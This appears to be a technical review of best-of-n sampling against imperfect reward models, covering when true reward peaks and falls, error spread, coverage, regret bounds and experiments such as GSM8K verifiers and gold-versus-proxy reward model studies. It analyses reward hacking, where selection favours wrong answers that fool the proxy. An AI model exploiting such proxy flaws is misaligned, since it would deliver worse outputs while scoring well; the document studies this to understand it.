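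Gao, Schulman and Hilton had seen true reward fall under heavy optimisation, which light-tailed errors can't cause if they are independent of quality. Having found light tails, Kwa and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that the errors depended on quality.

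## Can true reward fall when the errors are not heavy-tailed?

True reward can fall if the size of the error depends on the quality of the response. Independent Gaussian errors never make V(n) fall. But if Gaussian errors vary more for bad responses than for good ones, V(n) can drop below the base mean μ, and it can drop to zero when answers are either right or wrong.

This pattern could plausibly arise with mathematics problems. Correct solutions tend to resemble one another, so a reward model may give them all similar scores. Wrong solutions vary more. Most score badly, but a few may be polished enough to score higher than any correct one.

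### Which kind of dependence matters

An error that depends on quality doesn't always produce a peak. If R and ε are jointly Gaussian with covariance c, then R and S are also jointly Gaussian, so V(n) has no peak and falls only if R and S are negatively correlated. This requires c < −σ_R², which means the error drops by more than one point, on average, for each extra point of true reward.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. It describes a case where the two are correlated but the expected goal still grows without limit as the score threshold rises, at a rate that depends on their covariance.

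In these cases the average error changes with quality, but its spread around that average stays the same. If the spread also changes with quality, true reward can rise at first and then fall.

### The widest spread wins

Suppose that a response with true reward r has a Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation σ(r). Gui and colleagues prove that if R is bounded, σ(r) is continuous and largest at a single reward level r_σ, and the base policy can produce responses at or arbitrarily close to that level, then V(n) tends to r_σ as n grows. If the worst responses have the widest errors, best-of-n selection from a very large pool therefore returns the worst responses.

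For example, suppose the errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for right answers (R = 1) and 1.5 for wrong answers (R = 0). To score 10, a right answer needs an error of 9, which is nine standard deviations. A wrong answer needs an error of 10, which is only 6.7 standard deviations. If right and wrong answers were equally common, an answer scoring 10 would be nearly 60 million times as likely to be wrong as right.

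For a general reward r, the logarithm of the density at score s is

−s²/(2σ²(r)) + s·r/σ²(r) − r²/(2σ²(r)) − ln σ(r) + constant.

At extreme scores the first term dominates because it grows with s², and it depends on r only through the spread. The second term depends on r directly but grows only with s. If the spread is the same for every r, as in the independent Gaussian case, the first term is the same for all responses and the second favours the highest reward.

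When errors are proportional to the reward, the second term can break a tie. If S = R(1 + Z), with Z an independent Gaussian variable, the spread of the errors is proportional to |R|. With rewards from −2 to 1, the spread is widest at −2, so V(n) tends to −2. With rewards from −1 to 1, the spread is equal at both ends, and the second term favours 1. This explains why V(n) kept rising in Gui and colleagues' simulations with errors proportional to true reward when R was uniform or Gaussian, since both distributions were symmetric around zero.

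### How large the fall was in simulations

Gui and colleagues tested the result in 12 further settings. True reward was uniform between −√3 and √3, so its mean was 0 and its standard deviation 1. In six settings, the spread of the Gaussian error shrank as true reward rose, and was 7.4 times as large for the worst responses as for the best. In the other six, this pattern was reversed. They adjusted the overall noise level to give correlations from 0.5 to 0.95.

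When good responses had the wider errors, true reward was highest at 512 draws, the largest pool tested, at all six correlations. When bad responses had the wider errors, it peaked and then fell at four of them:

| Correlation | Peak n | Drop from the peak to 512 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.94 |
| 0.6 | 6 | Between 0.60 and 1.94 |
| 0.7 | 12 | Between 0.60 and 1.94 |
| 0.8 | 32 | 0.60 |

The best possible reward was about 1.73, so a drop of 1.94 must end below the base mean of zero. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, reward had not clearly fallen by 512 draws, although the theory gives the same limit of −1.73 for every correlation in this half of the settings.

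The setting with a correlation of 0.8 had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so the proxy ordered about five in six pairs of responses correctly. An evaluator who looked only at that figure would probably consider the proxy safe for large pools. A test for heavy tails in the scores would not have flagged the problem either, because the errors were light-tailed throughout.

### A race between the best right and best wrong answers

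For right-or-wrong answers, the spread doesn't have to be Gaussian, and the error can take any form. Yano and colleagues build on the observation in *Majority of the Bests* (2025) that best-of-n selection succeeds exactly when the top-scoring correct answer in the pool outscores the top-scoring wrong one.

If the base policy is right with probability p, a large pool of n answers contains about np correct ones and n(1 − p) wrong ones. Each group has its own distribution of scores, and the highest score in each group depends on the upper tail of that distribution. Yano and colleagues compare the two highest scores using extreme value theory, which describes how the maximum of many draws behaves. They look at the gap between the groups' typical best scores, relative to how much those best scores vary from pool to pool.

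- If the gap grows without limit in favour of the correct answers, the chance of success tends to 1.
- If it grows without limit in favour of the wrong answers, the chance of success tends to 0.
- If it settles at a finite value, so does the chance of success, somewhere between 0 and 1.

The same result has a simpler form in terms of the calibration curve. Let Λ(s) be the ratio of the density of correct answers' scores to the density of wrong answers' scores at s. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score s is correct are Λ(s) times p/(1 − p). Gui and colleagues point out that this formula needs no assumption about the error. As s grows, the chance that the answer is correct tends to 1 if Λ grows without limit, to p if Λ tends to 1, and to 0 if Λ tends to 0.

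### Four phases

The start of the curve depends on a different comparison. Let q be the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. A pool of two succeeds if both answers are correct, or if one is correct and outscores the other, so

V(2) − V(1) = p(1 − p)(2q − 1).

Hence the earlier rule that the second draw helps only if q is above one half. Combining this with the behaviour in large pools gives the four phases that Yano and colleagues describe:

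| Does a correct answer usually outscore a wrong one? | Whose upper tail dominates? | Typical V(n) | Gaussian condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct answers | Rises towards 1 | μ_c > μ_w, σ_c > σ_w |
| No | Correct answers | Falls, then rises towards 1 | μ_c < μ_w, σ_c > σ_w |
| Yes | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls towards 0 | μ_c > μ_w, σ_c < σ_w |
| No | Wrong answers | Falls towards 0 | μ_c < μ_w, σ_c < σ_w |

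Here μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' scores, and μ_w and σ_w are those of the wrong answers' scores. If the standard deviations are equal, the group with the higher mean supplies the top-scoring answer in large pools.

Yano and colleagues call the case in the third row reward hacking. Correct answers score higher on average, so the proxy looks good in pairwise tests and helps in small pools. In large pools, the wrong answers' wider spread matters more than their lower mean.

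The table is exact for Gaussian scores. The logarithm of Λ(s) is then quadratic in s, so the calibration curve turns exactly once if the spreads differ. V(n) can't turn more times than the calibration curve, so its initial direction and its limit as n grows determine its shape.

For other distributions, the third column describes only the typical case. The earlier trap example, in which 10% of answers were good and 0.1% were high-scoring traps, becomes an exception if one poor answer in a million is replaced with a correct one that outscores every trap. Correct answers then usually outscore wrong ones and also have the highest scores, so the first row applies. But V(n) rises to 0.95 at 44 draws, falls to 0.01 at 10,000, and then climbs towards 1.

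### A worked Gaussian example

The two kinds of answer in the earlier comparison at score 10 fit the third row. Correct answers have μ_c = 1 and σ_c = 1, and wrong answers have μ_w = 0 and σ_w = 1.5. Let the base policy be right 30% of the time. The odds that an answer with score s is correct are then

(0.3/0.7) × 1.5 × exp(−(s − 1)²/2 + s²/4.5).

The exponent is largest at s = 1.8, where the chance that the answer is correct is 0.49. A higher score is bad news from there on:

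| Score | Chance that the answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 1.8 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.05 |

About 14% of the base policy's answers score above 1.8. A pool of six or seven will therefore contain about one such answer on average, and larger pools will increasingly select from the part of the range where the chance of being correct is falling. Averaging over the winner's score gives V(n):

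| n | V(n) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.388 |
| 6 | 0.440 |
| 10 | 0.429 |
| 30 | 0.364 |
| 100 | 0.265 |
| 1,000 | 0.095 |

V(n) peaks at 6 draws, then falls below the base mean at about 67 draws and stays there. A random correct answer outscores a random wrong one 71% of the time.

### What the crossover formula measures

Yano and colleagues estimate where the wrong answers catch up. The best of n Gaussian scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. Setting this equal for the two groups gives

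μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n),

and solving for n gives

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

In the worked example, n* is e², or about 7.4, which is close to the true peak at n = 6. Yano and colleagues also found that n* agreed well with the best pool size in their simulations with Gaussian scores, and they use it to decide when to stop sampling. But they describe n* as a crossover scale, which is not necessarily the n that maximises V(n).

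One reason is that the formula ignores how many answers of each kind the pool contains. A more careful version replaces n with pn on the left side and (1 − p)n on the right. This version has no solution in the worked example because wrong answers outnumber correct ones by more than two to one, so the best wrong answer always scores higher by this measure. That fits the table above, where the chance of success never reaches one half. Another reason is that the √(2 ln n) approximation overstates the expected maximum, giving 1.97 instead of 1.35 at 7 draws.

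The main problem is that V(n) peaks before the crossover. The crossover is roughly the pool size at which the best correct and best wrong answers have equal scores, so success is about as likely as failure. The peak comes when one more draw becomes as likely to replace a correct winner with a wrong answer as the reverse. If correct answers have a large lead in small pools, V(n) can fall a long way before the crossover.

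When μ_c rises from 1 to 2 in the worked example, the formula gives n* = e⁸, or about 2,981 draws, but V(n) peaks at 0.74 with about 35 draws. By 2,981 draws it has fallen to 0.55, which is close to even odds. Someone who treated n* as the best pool size would draw about 85 times as many samples as needed and lose about a quarter of the achievable accuracy.

### Slow convergence when the correct answers win

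When V(n) tends to 1, it gets there much more slowly than it would with a perfect selector. A perfect selector fails only if the pool contains no correct answers, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so its failure rate shrinks exponentially. With Gaussian scores and σ_c above σ_w, Yano and colleagues find that the failure rate shrinks only like a power of n. Apart from more slowly changing factors, it is proportional to

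n^(−((σ_c/σ_w)² − 1)).

The paper also gives a version based on the extreme-value approximation, in which the exponent is 2(σ_c/σ_w − 1). The two exponents are close when the spreads are nearly equal, but only the earlier one is accurate for large n.

Swapping the spreads in the worked example, so that σ_c = 1.5 and σ_w = 1, shows the cost of an imperfect proxy even in the favourable phase:

| n | Failure rate with the proxy | Failure rate with a perfect selector |
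|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.297 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 0.022 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | Effectively 0 |

This proxy needs almost 100 draws to match a perfect selector with 10. If the spreads are equal, the exponent is zero, and only the slower decline of the independent Gaussian case remains.

Best-of-n selection can also succeed when scores are heavy-tailed. If the chance that a correct answer scores above t falls like t^(−a), and the chance for a wrong answer falls like t^(−b) with b larger than a, the highest scores come mostly from correct answers. The failure rate then shrinks like n^(−(b/a − 1)), according to Yano and colleagues' formula for such tails.

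### When heavy tails and unequal spreads combine

Gui and colleagues rank the factors that decide which group dominates at extreme scores. The group with the heavier tail dominates. If the tails have the same shape, the group with the larger spread does, and reward matters only if the spreads are also equal. This ordering holds for tails that decay like exp(−a·s^β), where β sets the shape and a larger a means a narrower spread.

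With power-law tails, an unequal spread changes the odds that an extreme-scoring answer is correct by a fixed factor. Suppose the errors in the worked example follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom instead of a Gaussian, with the same scales of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones. At extreme scores, each group's density is proportional to the cube of its scale, so Λ tends to 1/1.5³, or about 0.30, and the chance that the winner is correct tends to 0.11. This is below the base mean of 0.3, which independent errors could never cause, however heavy their tails. With Gaussian errors, the limit is 0. When errors spread more widely on bad answers, a light tail therefore gives the worse limit, because bad answers eventually make up nearly all of the extreme scores.

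### A counterexample with a different limit

Thomas (2023) advised in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* that an optimiser can go "full speed ahead" if the error is independent and light-tailed. A comment on that post asked whether independence is necessary, or whether it's enough for the error to be unbiased and light-tailed at every level of true reward. The commenter offered a counterexample to the weaker condition, in which true reward R is a standard Gaussian and the error is Gaussian with variance 4 if R lies between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. The commenter thought that the average true reward of responses scoring above a threshold would tend to 0 as the threshold rises.

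If every response had an error with variance 4, the average true reward at score t would be t/5, so drawing more samples would raise the selected response's average true reward without limit. In the counterexample, a response can reach a high score t in two ways. It can have R = t and no error, with density proportional to exp(−t²/2), or a true reward r inside the band and a large error, with density proportional to exp(−r²/2 − (t − r)²/8). The second way is far more common at high scores, so nearly all the top-scoring responses come from the band, as the commenter expected.

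The limit, however, is 1. Expanding the second expression and dropping the part that doesn't depend on r leaves

exp(t·r/4) · exp(−5r²/8).

As t grows, the second factor stays fixed while the first gives more and more weight to higher values of r, so true reward moves towards the upper edge of the band. Its average is 0.56 at a score of 10, 0.77 at 20 and 0.96 at 100. Gains from selection level off at 1.

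The commenter was still right to worry about such errors, because V(n) falls a long way before it approaches that limit:

| n | V(n) if every error has variance 4 | V(n) in the counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 30 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.41 |

Removing errors outside the band helps slightly in a small pool, because responses with R above 1 are scored at exactly their true reward. But a response with a true reward of 2 then competes with mediocre responses whose scores are 2 or 3 points too high by chance. Large pools contain many of these overrated responses, and excellent responses, which no longer benefit from errors, are too rare to offset them. V(n) is lowest at about 100 draws and then rises, but it would take more than a hundred million draws to return to 0.61.

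## How does the base policy's chance of producing good responses change the answer?

Selection can only return a response that the base policy has drawn. When good responses are rare, finding one takes a larger pool, which also gives the proxy's rare mistakes more chances to appear. Coverage, the probability that the base policy gives to good responses, therefore affects both where V(n) peaks and how high it peaks.

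### Finding a good response with a perfect selector

For right-or-wrong answers and a base policy that is right with probability p, a perfect selector fails only if all n answers are wrong, so

V(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With about 1/p draws, the chance of drawing at least one good response is roughly 63%. Reaching 99% takes about 4.6/p draws, which is 44 when p is 10%, 459 when it is 1% and 4,603 when it is 0.1%. V(n) rises with n for every p, so a low p can't cause a decline on its own.

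The single number p doesn't show whether some kinds of good response are much rarer than others. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer measure, called the coverage profile. For a target distribution, such as the responses of an ideal model, the profile gives the share of responses that are at least N times as likely under the target as under the base policy, as a function of N. If the target gives a certain proof 10% of the time and the base policy gives it 0.01% of the time, the ratio is 1,000, and a pool of 100 will almost certainly miss it.

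Chen and colleagues prove that with a perfect selector and about N draws, ignoring logarithmic factors, the success rate is lower than the target's by at most about the coverage profile at N. They also compared checkpoints of models they trained on a graph reasoning task. The coverage profile and the KL divergence predicted success about equally well for small pools, but the coverage profile did better for larger ones. During training, the KL divergence kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse.

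### Finding traps as well

In the trap example, V(n) peaks where one more draw becomes more likely to replace a good winner with a trap than to replace a poor winner with a good response. The table keeps traps at 0.1% of draws and varies the share of good responses.

| Good responses | Peak n | V(n) at the peak | Perfect selector at the same n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 239 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
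| 0.1% | 693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.01% | 953 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Cutting the share of good responses from 10% to 1% moves the peak only about five times further out, rather than ten, because traps have started to appear in pools of that size. However rare good responses become, the peak never moves past about 1,000 draws, the size at which a typical pool contains one trap.

When both kinds of response are rare, the height of the peak depends almost entirely on the ratio of good responses to traps. If there are k good responses for every trap, the height is approximately

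(1 + k)^(−1/k) · k/(1 + k).

When good responses and traps are both ten times rarer, the best achievable result hardly changes, but reaching it takes about ten times as many draws. This is why the hard prompts in the earlier mixture peaked at 460 draws instead of 44.

Using the wrong n can forfeit much of the achievable reward. Tuning n to 44 on prompts with 10% good responses and then using it on prompts with 1% gives a true reward of 0.34 instead of the achievable 0.72. However, best-of-n stays better than a random draw up to a larger n when good responses are rarer, because the base mean is so low. With 1% good responses, V(n) stays above the base mean until about 4,600 draws, twice as many as with 10%.

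Coverage moves the peak much less if the proxy's mistakes are common. In the earlier Gaussian example, where wrong answers had the wider spread of scores, V(n) peaked at 6 draws with 30% right answers. With 1% right answers, it peaks at 7 draws, with a value of only 0.018. Above a score of 1.8, a higher score makes an answer less likely to be right. About one wrong answer in nine scores above 1.8, so even a small pool usually contains one.

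That turning point stays at 1.8 for any p. Changing p multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the same factor at every score, so it can't turn a rising calibration curve into a falling one. This assumes that the score distributions of right and wrong answers don't change. A weaker base policy that also makes stranger mistakes could change them and move the turning point.

### How far an error of a given size can mislead

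We needed the whole distribution of scores to work out these examples. Often we know only the proxy's average error, and we then have to ask how much damage an error of that size could do.

Let e be the root-mean-square error of the proxy on the base policy's own responses, meaning that e² is the average of ε². Best-of-n selection gives a response at rank u a weight of n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the winner's average error is the average of ε times this weight. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The root-mean-square of the weight is

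√(∫₀¹ n²u²ⁿ⁻² du) = n/√(2n − 1).

The winner's average proxy score and its average true reward therefore differ by at most

e · n/√(2n − 1),

which grows like √(n/2) for large n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the slightly looser bound √n·e. It follows from the fact that selection multiplies the probability of any response by at most n.

In the original trap example, e is 0.063. At 44 draws, the bound on the overrating is 0.30 and the actual overrating is 0.09. At 1,000 draws, the bound is 1.41 and the actual overrating is 1.26. The two are close at 1,000 draws because a typical pool of that size contains about one trap, so nearly all of the proxy's error is on responses that are likely to be selected.

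The same bound limits the loss compared with a perfect selector. The winner's proxy score is at least as high as that of the truly best response in the pool. The winner can therefore be worse only to the extent that the proxy overrates it or underrates the best response. Each of these errors averages at most e·n/√(2n − 1), so for right-or-wrong answers

V(n) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − 2e · n/√(2n − 1).

With e = 0.01, this guarantee peaks at 0.90 near 45 draws when p = 10%, and at 0.71 near 320 draws when p = 1%. Lower coverage again makes the peak later and lower, but this is the peak of the guarantee, not of V(n) itself.

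### Coverage as a ratio

Huang and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers rewards that don't simply mark a response right or wrong. They compare best-of-n with a comparator, any policy one would like to match. The regret is the comparator's expected true reward minus V(n).

Coverage is measured by the ratio of a response's probability under the comparator to its probability under the base policy. The coverage coefficient C is the average of this ratio over the comparator's responses, so a larger C means worse coverage. The uniform coverage coefficient C∞ is the largest ratio for any response, so it is never below C.

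If the comparator is the base policy restricted to its right answers, every ratio is 1/p, so C and C∞ are both 1/p. In other cases, C∞ can be much larger than C. For example, suppose the base policy gives response i a probability of 3/4ⁱ, for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose the comparator gives response i a probability of 1/2ⁱ for the first 20 responses and divides the remaining probability among the others in proportion to their probabilities under the base policy. Then C is about 7.7 and C∞ is about a million. C stays small because the responses with enormous ratios are so rare under the comparator that they add little to the average.

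Huang and colleagues prove that, once n is large enough compared with C, the regret is at most a constant times

R_max · C · log(R_max/e²)/n + √n · e,

where R_max is the maximum reward. The proof has three steps.

1. Imagine choosing from the pool with a rule that imitates the comparator. It can't imitate responses that the comparator gives much more than n times as often as the base policy does. These make up at most about C/n of the comparator's responses.
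2. Best-of-n returns the highest proxy score in the pool, so its winner scores at least as well as the imitation rule's choice.
3. Convert both proxy scores back to true reward. The error on the winner averages at most √n·e, and the error on the imitation is smaller because n is larger than C.

The bound is smallest when its two parts are about equal. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with R_max = 1, this happens at

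n ≈ (C/e)^(2/3), where the regret is about C^(1/3) · e^(2/3).

With C = 10 and e = 0.01, that is 100 draws, and each part of the bound is 0.1. Raising C to 100 with the same e increases the number of draws to about 460 and each part of the bound to about 0.22.

### A proxy that makes a large pool harmful

Huang and colleagues show that no better proof could remove the √n·e term. For any given n, they construct a problem in which best-of-n loses an amount of that order. They put a large error on a rare response, one with probability of about 3/n. Its error contributes very little to e², so the proxy can overrate the response by an amount proportional to √n·e.

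With n = 1,024, e = 0.01, and a base policy that gives response i a probability of 3/4ⁱ, response 5 has probability 3/1,024. It has the lowest true reward, 0.443, and the highest proxy score, 0.557. Every other response has a true reward slightly above 0.5 and a proxy score slightly below. The pool contains response 5 about 95% of the time, and best-of-n returns it whenever it appears. The expected true reward of best-of-n is therefore 0.446, compared with 0.502 for a single random draw.

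They also show that best-of-n can't in general guarantee regret below the order of e^(2/3), even if n is chosen using C and e. The best regret that any method can guarantee shrinks faster, in proportion to e. If a better reward model makes e a thousand times smaller, the regret best-of-n can guarantee falls by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for an ideal method.

The difficult problem in these lower bounds may depend on n, so the theorem covers someone who chooses n using only C and e. It doesn't rule out doing better by measuring true reward on the actual task and choosing n from the results.

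### Why right-or-wrong answers are easier

Best-of-n does better if C∞ is small. The regret is then at most a constant times

R_max · exp(−n/C∞) + √n · e.

The first part now falls exponentially with n instead of as 1/n, so a much smaller pool makes it negligible. Setting n to about C∞·log(R_max/e) gives a regret of order √C∞·e, apart from a logarithmic factor. This matches the best guarantee any method can achieve when C and C∞ are equal.

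C and C∞ are equal for right-or-wrong answers when the comparator is the base policy restricted to right answers, so tuned best-of-n is close to optimal there. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this but expect C and C∞ to differ under finer measures of quality, such as whether every step of a proof is correct. A flawless proof might be a million times rarer than a merely acceptable one.

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies problems with a single correct answer, where the selector may submit its top k answers and succeeds if any of them is correct. If n is at most 1/p, the regret is constant on some problem, because the pool may well lack the right answer. For larger n, the worst-case regret is at least of order √(n·e²/k), up to a maximum of order 1. Submitting four times as many answers therefore only halves this lower bound.

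### The same question in terms of win rate

Sriraman and Block change how both the proxy's error and success are measured. They object to root-mean-square error, e, because doubling every proxy score changes e but not the response that best-of-n selects. They instead use the pairwise error, d, which is how often the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two random responses is better. A tie in one but not the other counts as half a disagreement. They measure success by win rate, here against a fresh draw from the base policy.

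The excess mass at M measures how poorly the base policy covers the comparator. It is the sum over all responses of the comparator's probability minus M times the base policy's, with negative differences counted as zero. If the comparator is the base policy restricted to its right answers, and the base policy's chance p of a right answer is 10%, the excess mass is 1 − M/10 up to M = 10 and zero above that.

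They prove that the loss in win rate is at most a constant times

n · d · log(1/d) + the excess mass at n/log(1/d).

Selection multiplies the rate of disagreement by at most n, which gives the n·d in the first term. They also prove that every method loses, on some problem, at least a constant times the minimum over all M of the sum of M·d and the excess mass at M. Tuned best-of-n is therefore optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

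"Optimal" here describes the best n. The n·d term still grows with n, and Sriraman and Block say plainly that best-of-n remains open to reward hacking in their setting. The trap example confirms this. For right-or-wrong answers, the win rate against the base policy is

½ + (V(n) − μ)/2,

so it peaks and falls exactly when V(n) does. It is 0.92 at 44 draws and 0.63 at 1,000, and it tends to 0.45, which is worse than a random draw. The pairwise error is only 0.0011.

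Several selection rules aim to avoid the decline. They include Huang and colleagues' InferenceTimePessimism, Sriraman and Block's excess-mass-regularised best-of-n, Di and colleagues' Best-of-Majority, and Soft Best-of-N, which Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*.

### Why the two results are compatible

Best-of-n is suboptimal under one theorem and optimal under the other, but the theorems make different assumptions about the proxy. A small e allows the proxy to put responses in the wrong order as long as it is never far off, whereas a small d does not. In Huang and colleagues' construction, two random draws from the base policy are different responses 40% of the time, and when they are, the proxy almost always prefers the worse one. Its pairwise error is therefore about 0.4, close to the maximum for that base policy, even though e is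 only 0.01. Sriraman and Block's guarantee is not useful for such a proxy.

Sriraman and Block instead say that the earlier lower bounds rely on rare responses that greatly affect expected reward but hardly affect win rate. Their explanation doesn't fit this construction, where best-of-1,024 nearly always returns the response with the lowest true reward and so loses almost every comparison.

Their explanation does identify a real difference between the two measures of success. Suppose that most responses have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and one in 10,000 has a true reward of 1. With a perfect proxy, best-of-100 has a win rate of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. Its expected true reward is only 0.11, because the 100 samples usually don't include one of the exceptional responses. Best-of-100 therefore works well for a user who wants a better answer than usual, but it provides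 little of the possible value to someone searching for a breakthrough.

Even when the pairwise error is small, the loss in expected reward can also be arbitrarily large if rewards have no upper limit. Multiplying every true reward by 1,000 leaves all the comparisons unchanged but makes any loss 1,000 times larger. Sriraman and Block prove this. Their preference for win rate seems right for chat, but less so for tasks where a rare excellent answer is worth far more than a good one.

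The two papers disagree much less about right-or-wrong answers. Both conclude that best-of-n is close to optimal when n is tuned and that a large, untuned n can be harmful.

### A falling guarantee is not a falling V(n)

The guarantees in both papers get worse as n grows, but this doesn't show that true reward falls for any particular proxy. Each bound covers every proxy with a given error, and the worst proxy can be a different one at each n, whereas V(n) describes a single proxy as n changes.

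The table compares two proxies, both with e = 0.01, for a base policy that is right 10% of the time. The first adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the true reward. The second matches the true reward except on one response in 10,000, a wrong answer that it scores just above the right ones. The guarantee column uses the earlier formula for right-or-wrong answers.

| n | Guarantee | V(n) with Gaussian noise | V(n) with rare traps |
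|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 50,000 | None | 1.00 | 0.01 |

At 5,000 draws the guarantee has vanished, but the proxy with Gaussian noise still selects a right answer essentially every time. To win, a wrong answer would need an error about 100 standard deviations larger than a right answer's. With rare traps, true reward does collapse, but it peaks at 66 draws, while the guarantee peaks near 45.

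Huang and colleagues' lower bound, a loss of √n·e, uses a new problem for each n, with a rarer and more overrated response each time. If the proxy built for 1,024 draws stays fixed while n increases, best-of-n returns response 5 more reliably, and the regret levels off at 0.06. By contrast, √n·e reaches 10 at a million draws, which is more than the whole range of true reward.

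## Do real language models and reward models behave as the theory predicts?

Experiments can show which calibration curves real reward models produce, and whether a downturn has a cause that the theory describes, such as wrong answers whose scores spread more widely than those of correct answers. They can't test the formula for V(n) or the limit on how many times V(n) changes direction, because both are theorems.

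### The first measurements, in 2021 and 2022

Cobbe and colleagues wrote GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, for experiments with models from the GPT-3 family. They trained one model to write solutions, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and marked each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the probability that a solution is correct. Choosing the solution the verifier scored highest out of 100 improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

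The fall in accuracy past 400 solutions per problem occurred with a 6-billion-parameter verifier. Since the value of the next draw depends mainly on Q near rank 1 − 1/n, the fall implies that Q turns down in roughly the top 0.25% of solutions. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to solutions that fool the verifier.

They also ran into the coverage problem. Over 100 passes through the training data, the solution-writing model's accuracy on a single guess kept improving, but the chance that at least one of 100 guesses was right peaked within the first few passes and then dropped, because the model had become overconfident and its guesses less varied. They therefore stopped training after two passes.

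Gao and colleagues studied quality that no program can mark. They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judges, trained smaller proxies on its preferences, and tracked the gold score as they selected harder on the proxy. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, they fitted the gain in gold score from best-of-n with

d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants for each proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The KL divergence grows roughly like ln n, so this decline is very slow in n. A proxy that peaked at 100 draws would take about five million to lose its whole gain.

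The first term, αd, is close to what the Gaussian model predicts, because m(n) grows like √(2 ln n). The second term subtracts a fixed amount each time n grows by a fixed factor. A calibration curve would have this effect if average true reward dropped by β each time the rank became e (about 2.7) times rarer. The fit eventually falls below any limit, which a bounded reward can't do, so it can only describe the range that Gao and colleagues measured.

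The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. A larger base policy gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence. This result looks more like the Gaussian example with wider errors on wrong answers, where the proxy's mistakes were common and coverage hardly moved the peak. In the trap example, better coverage made the peak come much earlier.

### When a second reward model stands in for the truth

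Khalaf and colleagues used the same design. Their gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. Their base policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxies had 44 million parameters each. They trained proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 and 80,000 preference pairs, with either correct labels or 25% of the labels randomly corrupted, and repeated each setting with four random seeds. The resulting 32 proxies each scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

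With some proxies, the gold score peaked and then fell as the pool grew, even when the labels were clean. The peaks were more pronounced with corrupted labels, and more apparent when the proxy was trained on fewer pairs. With other proxies, the gold score fell from the first extra draw. In some runs with corrupted labels and 20,000 or 80,000 pairs, it fell or stayed flat over small and medium pools, then rose in large ones. The paper shows these results as plotted curves, so the sizes of the falls are hard to compare.

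The late upturns are the least secure of these findings because the estimate is noisiest near n = 12,600, where each prompt contributes little more than the gold score of its single top-scoring response. Khalaf and colleagues conjecture that a proxy with little training data misjudges responses unevenly, so small pools give a deceptive gain, and that with more data the errors may surface early and the decline may start at once. The second conjecture is odd, since more training data would normally make an immediate decline less likely.

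They also tested a flaw they added by hand. They generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and reversed the relation between proxy and true reward at the top of the score range, for as few as 5% of responses. True reward rose and then fell as n grew. The formula guarantees a fall for this kind of flaw, so the test checks the calculation but doesn't measure how often reward models have such flaws.

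*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* measures how the height of the peak depends on the amount of training data. The gold model was a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, and the base policy was Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and were trained on M preference comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. Each proxy then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The peak height was the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n tested.

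Their theory sets two ceilings on the gain in true reward, on the assumption that true rewards are Gaussian. With a KL divergence of K from the base policy, the gain can't exceed σ_R√(2K). It also can't exceed

σ_R√(2 ln(1 + 2hM)),

where h is the share of all responses that are relevant to the prompt at hand. M comparisons mention at most 2M responses, and the proxy has no information about the others. The best it can do is pick the best of the relevant responses it knows about, and the expected maximum of that many Gaussian draws has this limit.

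The measured peaks followed the predicted form closely. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a linear fit in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A linear fit in ln M explained 99.0%, and it was slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, trained on clean labels, √(ln M) fit better than ln M. Either way, peak gain grows slowly with more data. If it were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

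There are three reasons for caution. Every training prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the proxy with M = 600 was trained on only two prompts, and the experiment varied prompt diversity along with the amount of data. A curve that was still rising at 8,192 draws also counts as having peaked there. Finally, the theory only sets an upper limit on true reward, so a curve that levels off at that limit fits the theory as well as one that peaks and falls.

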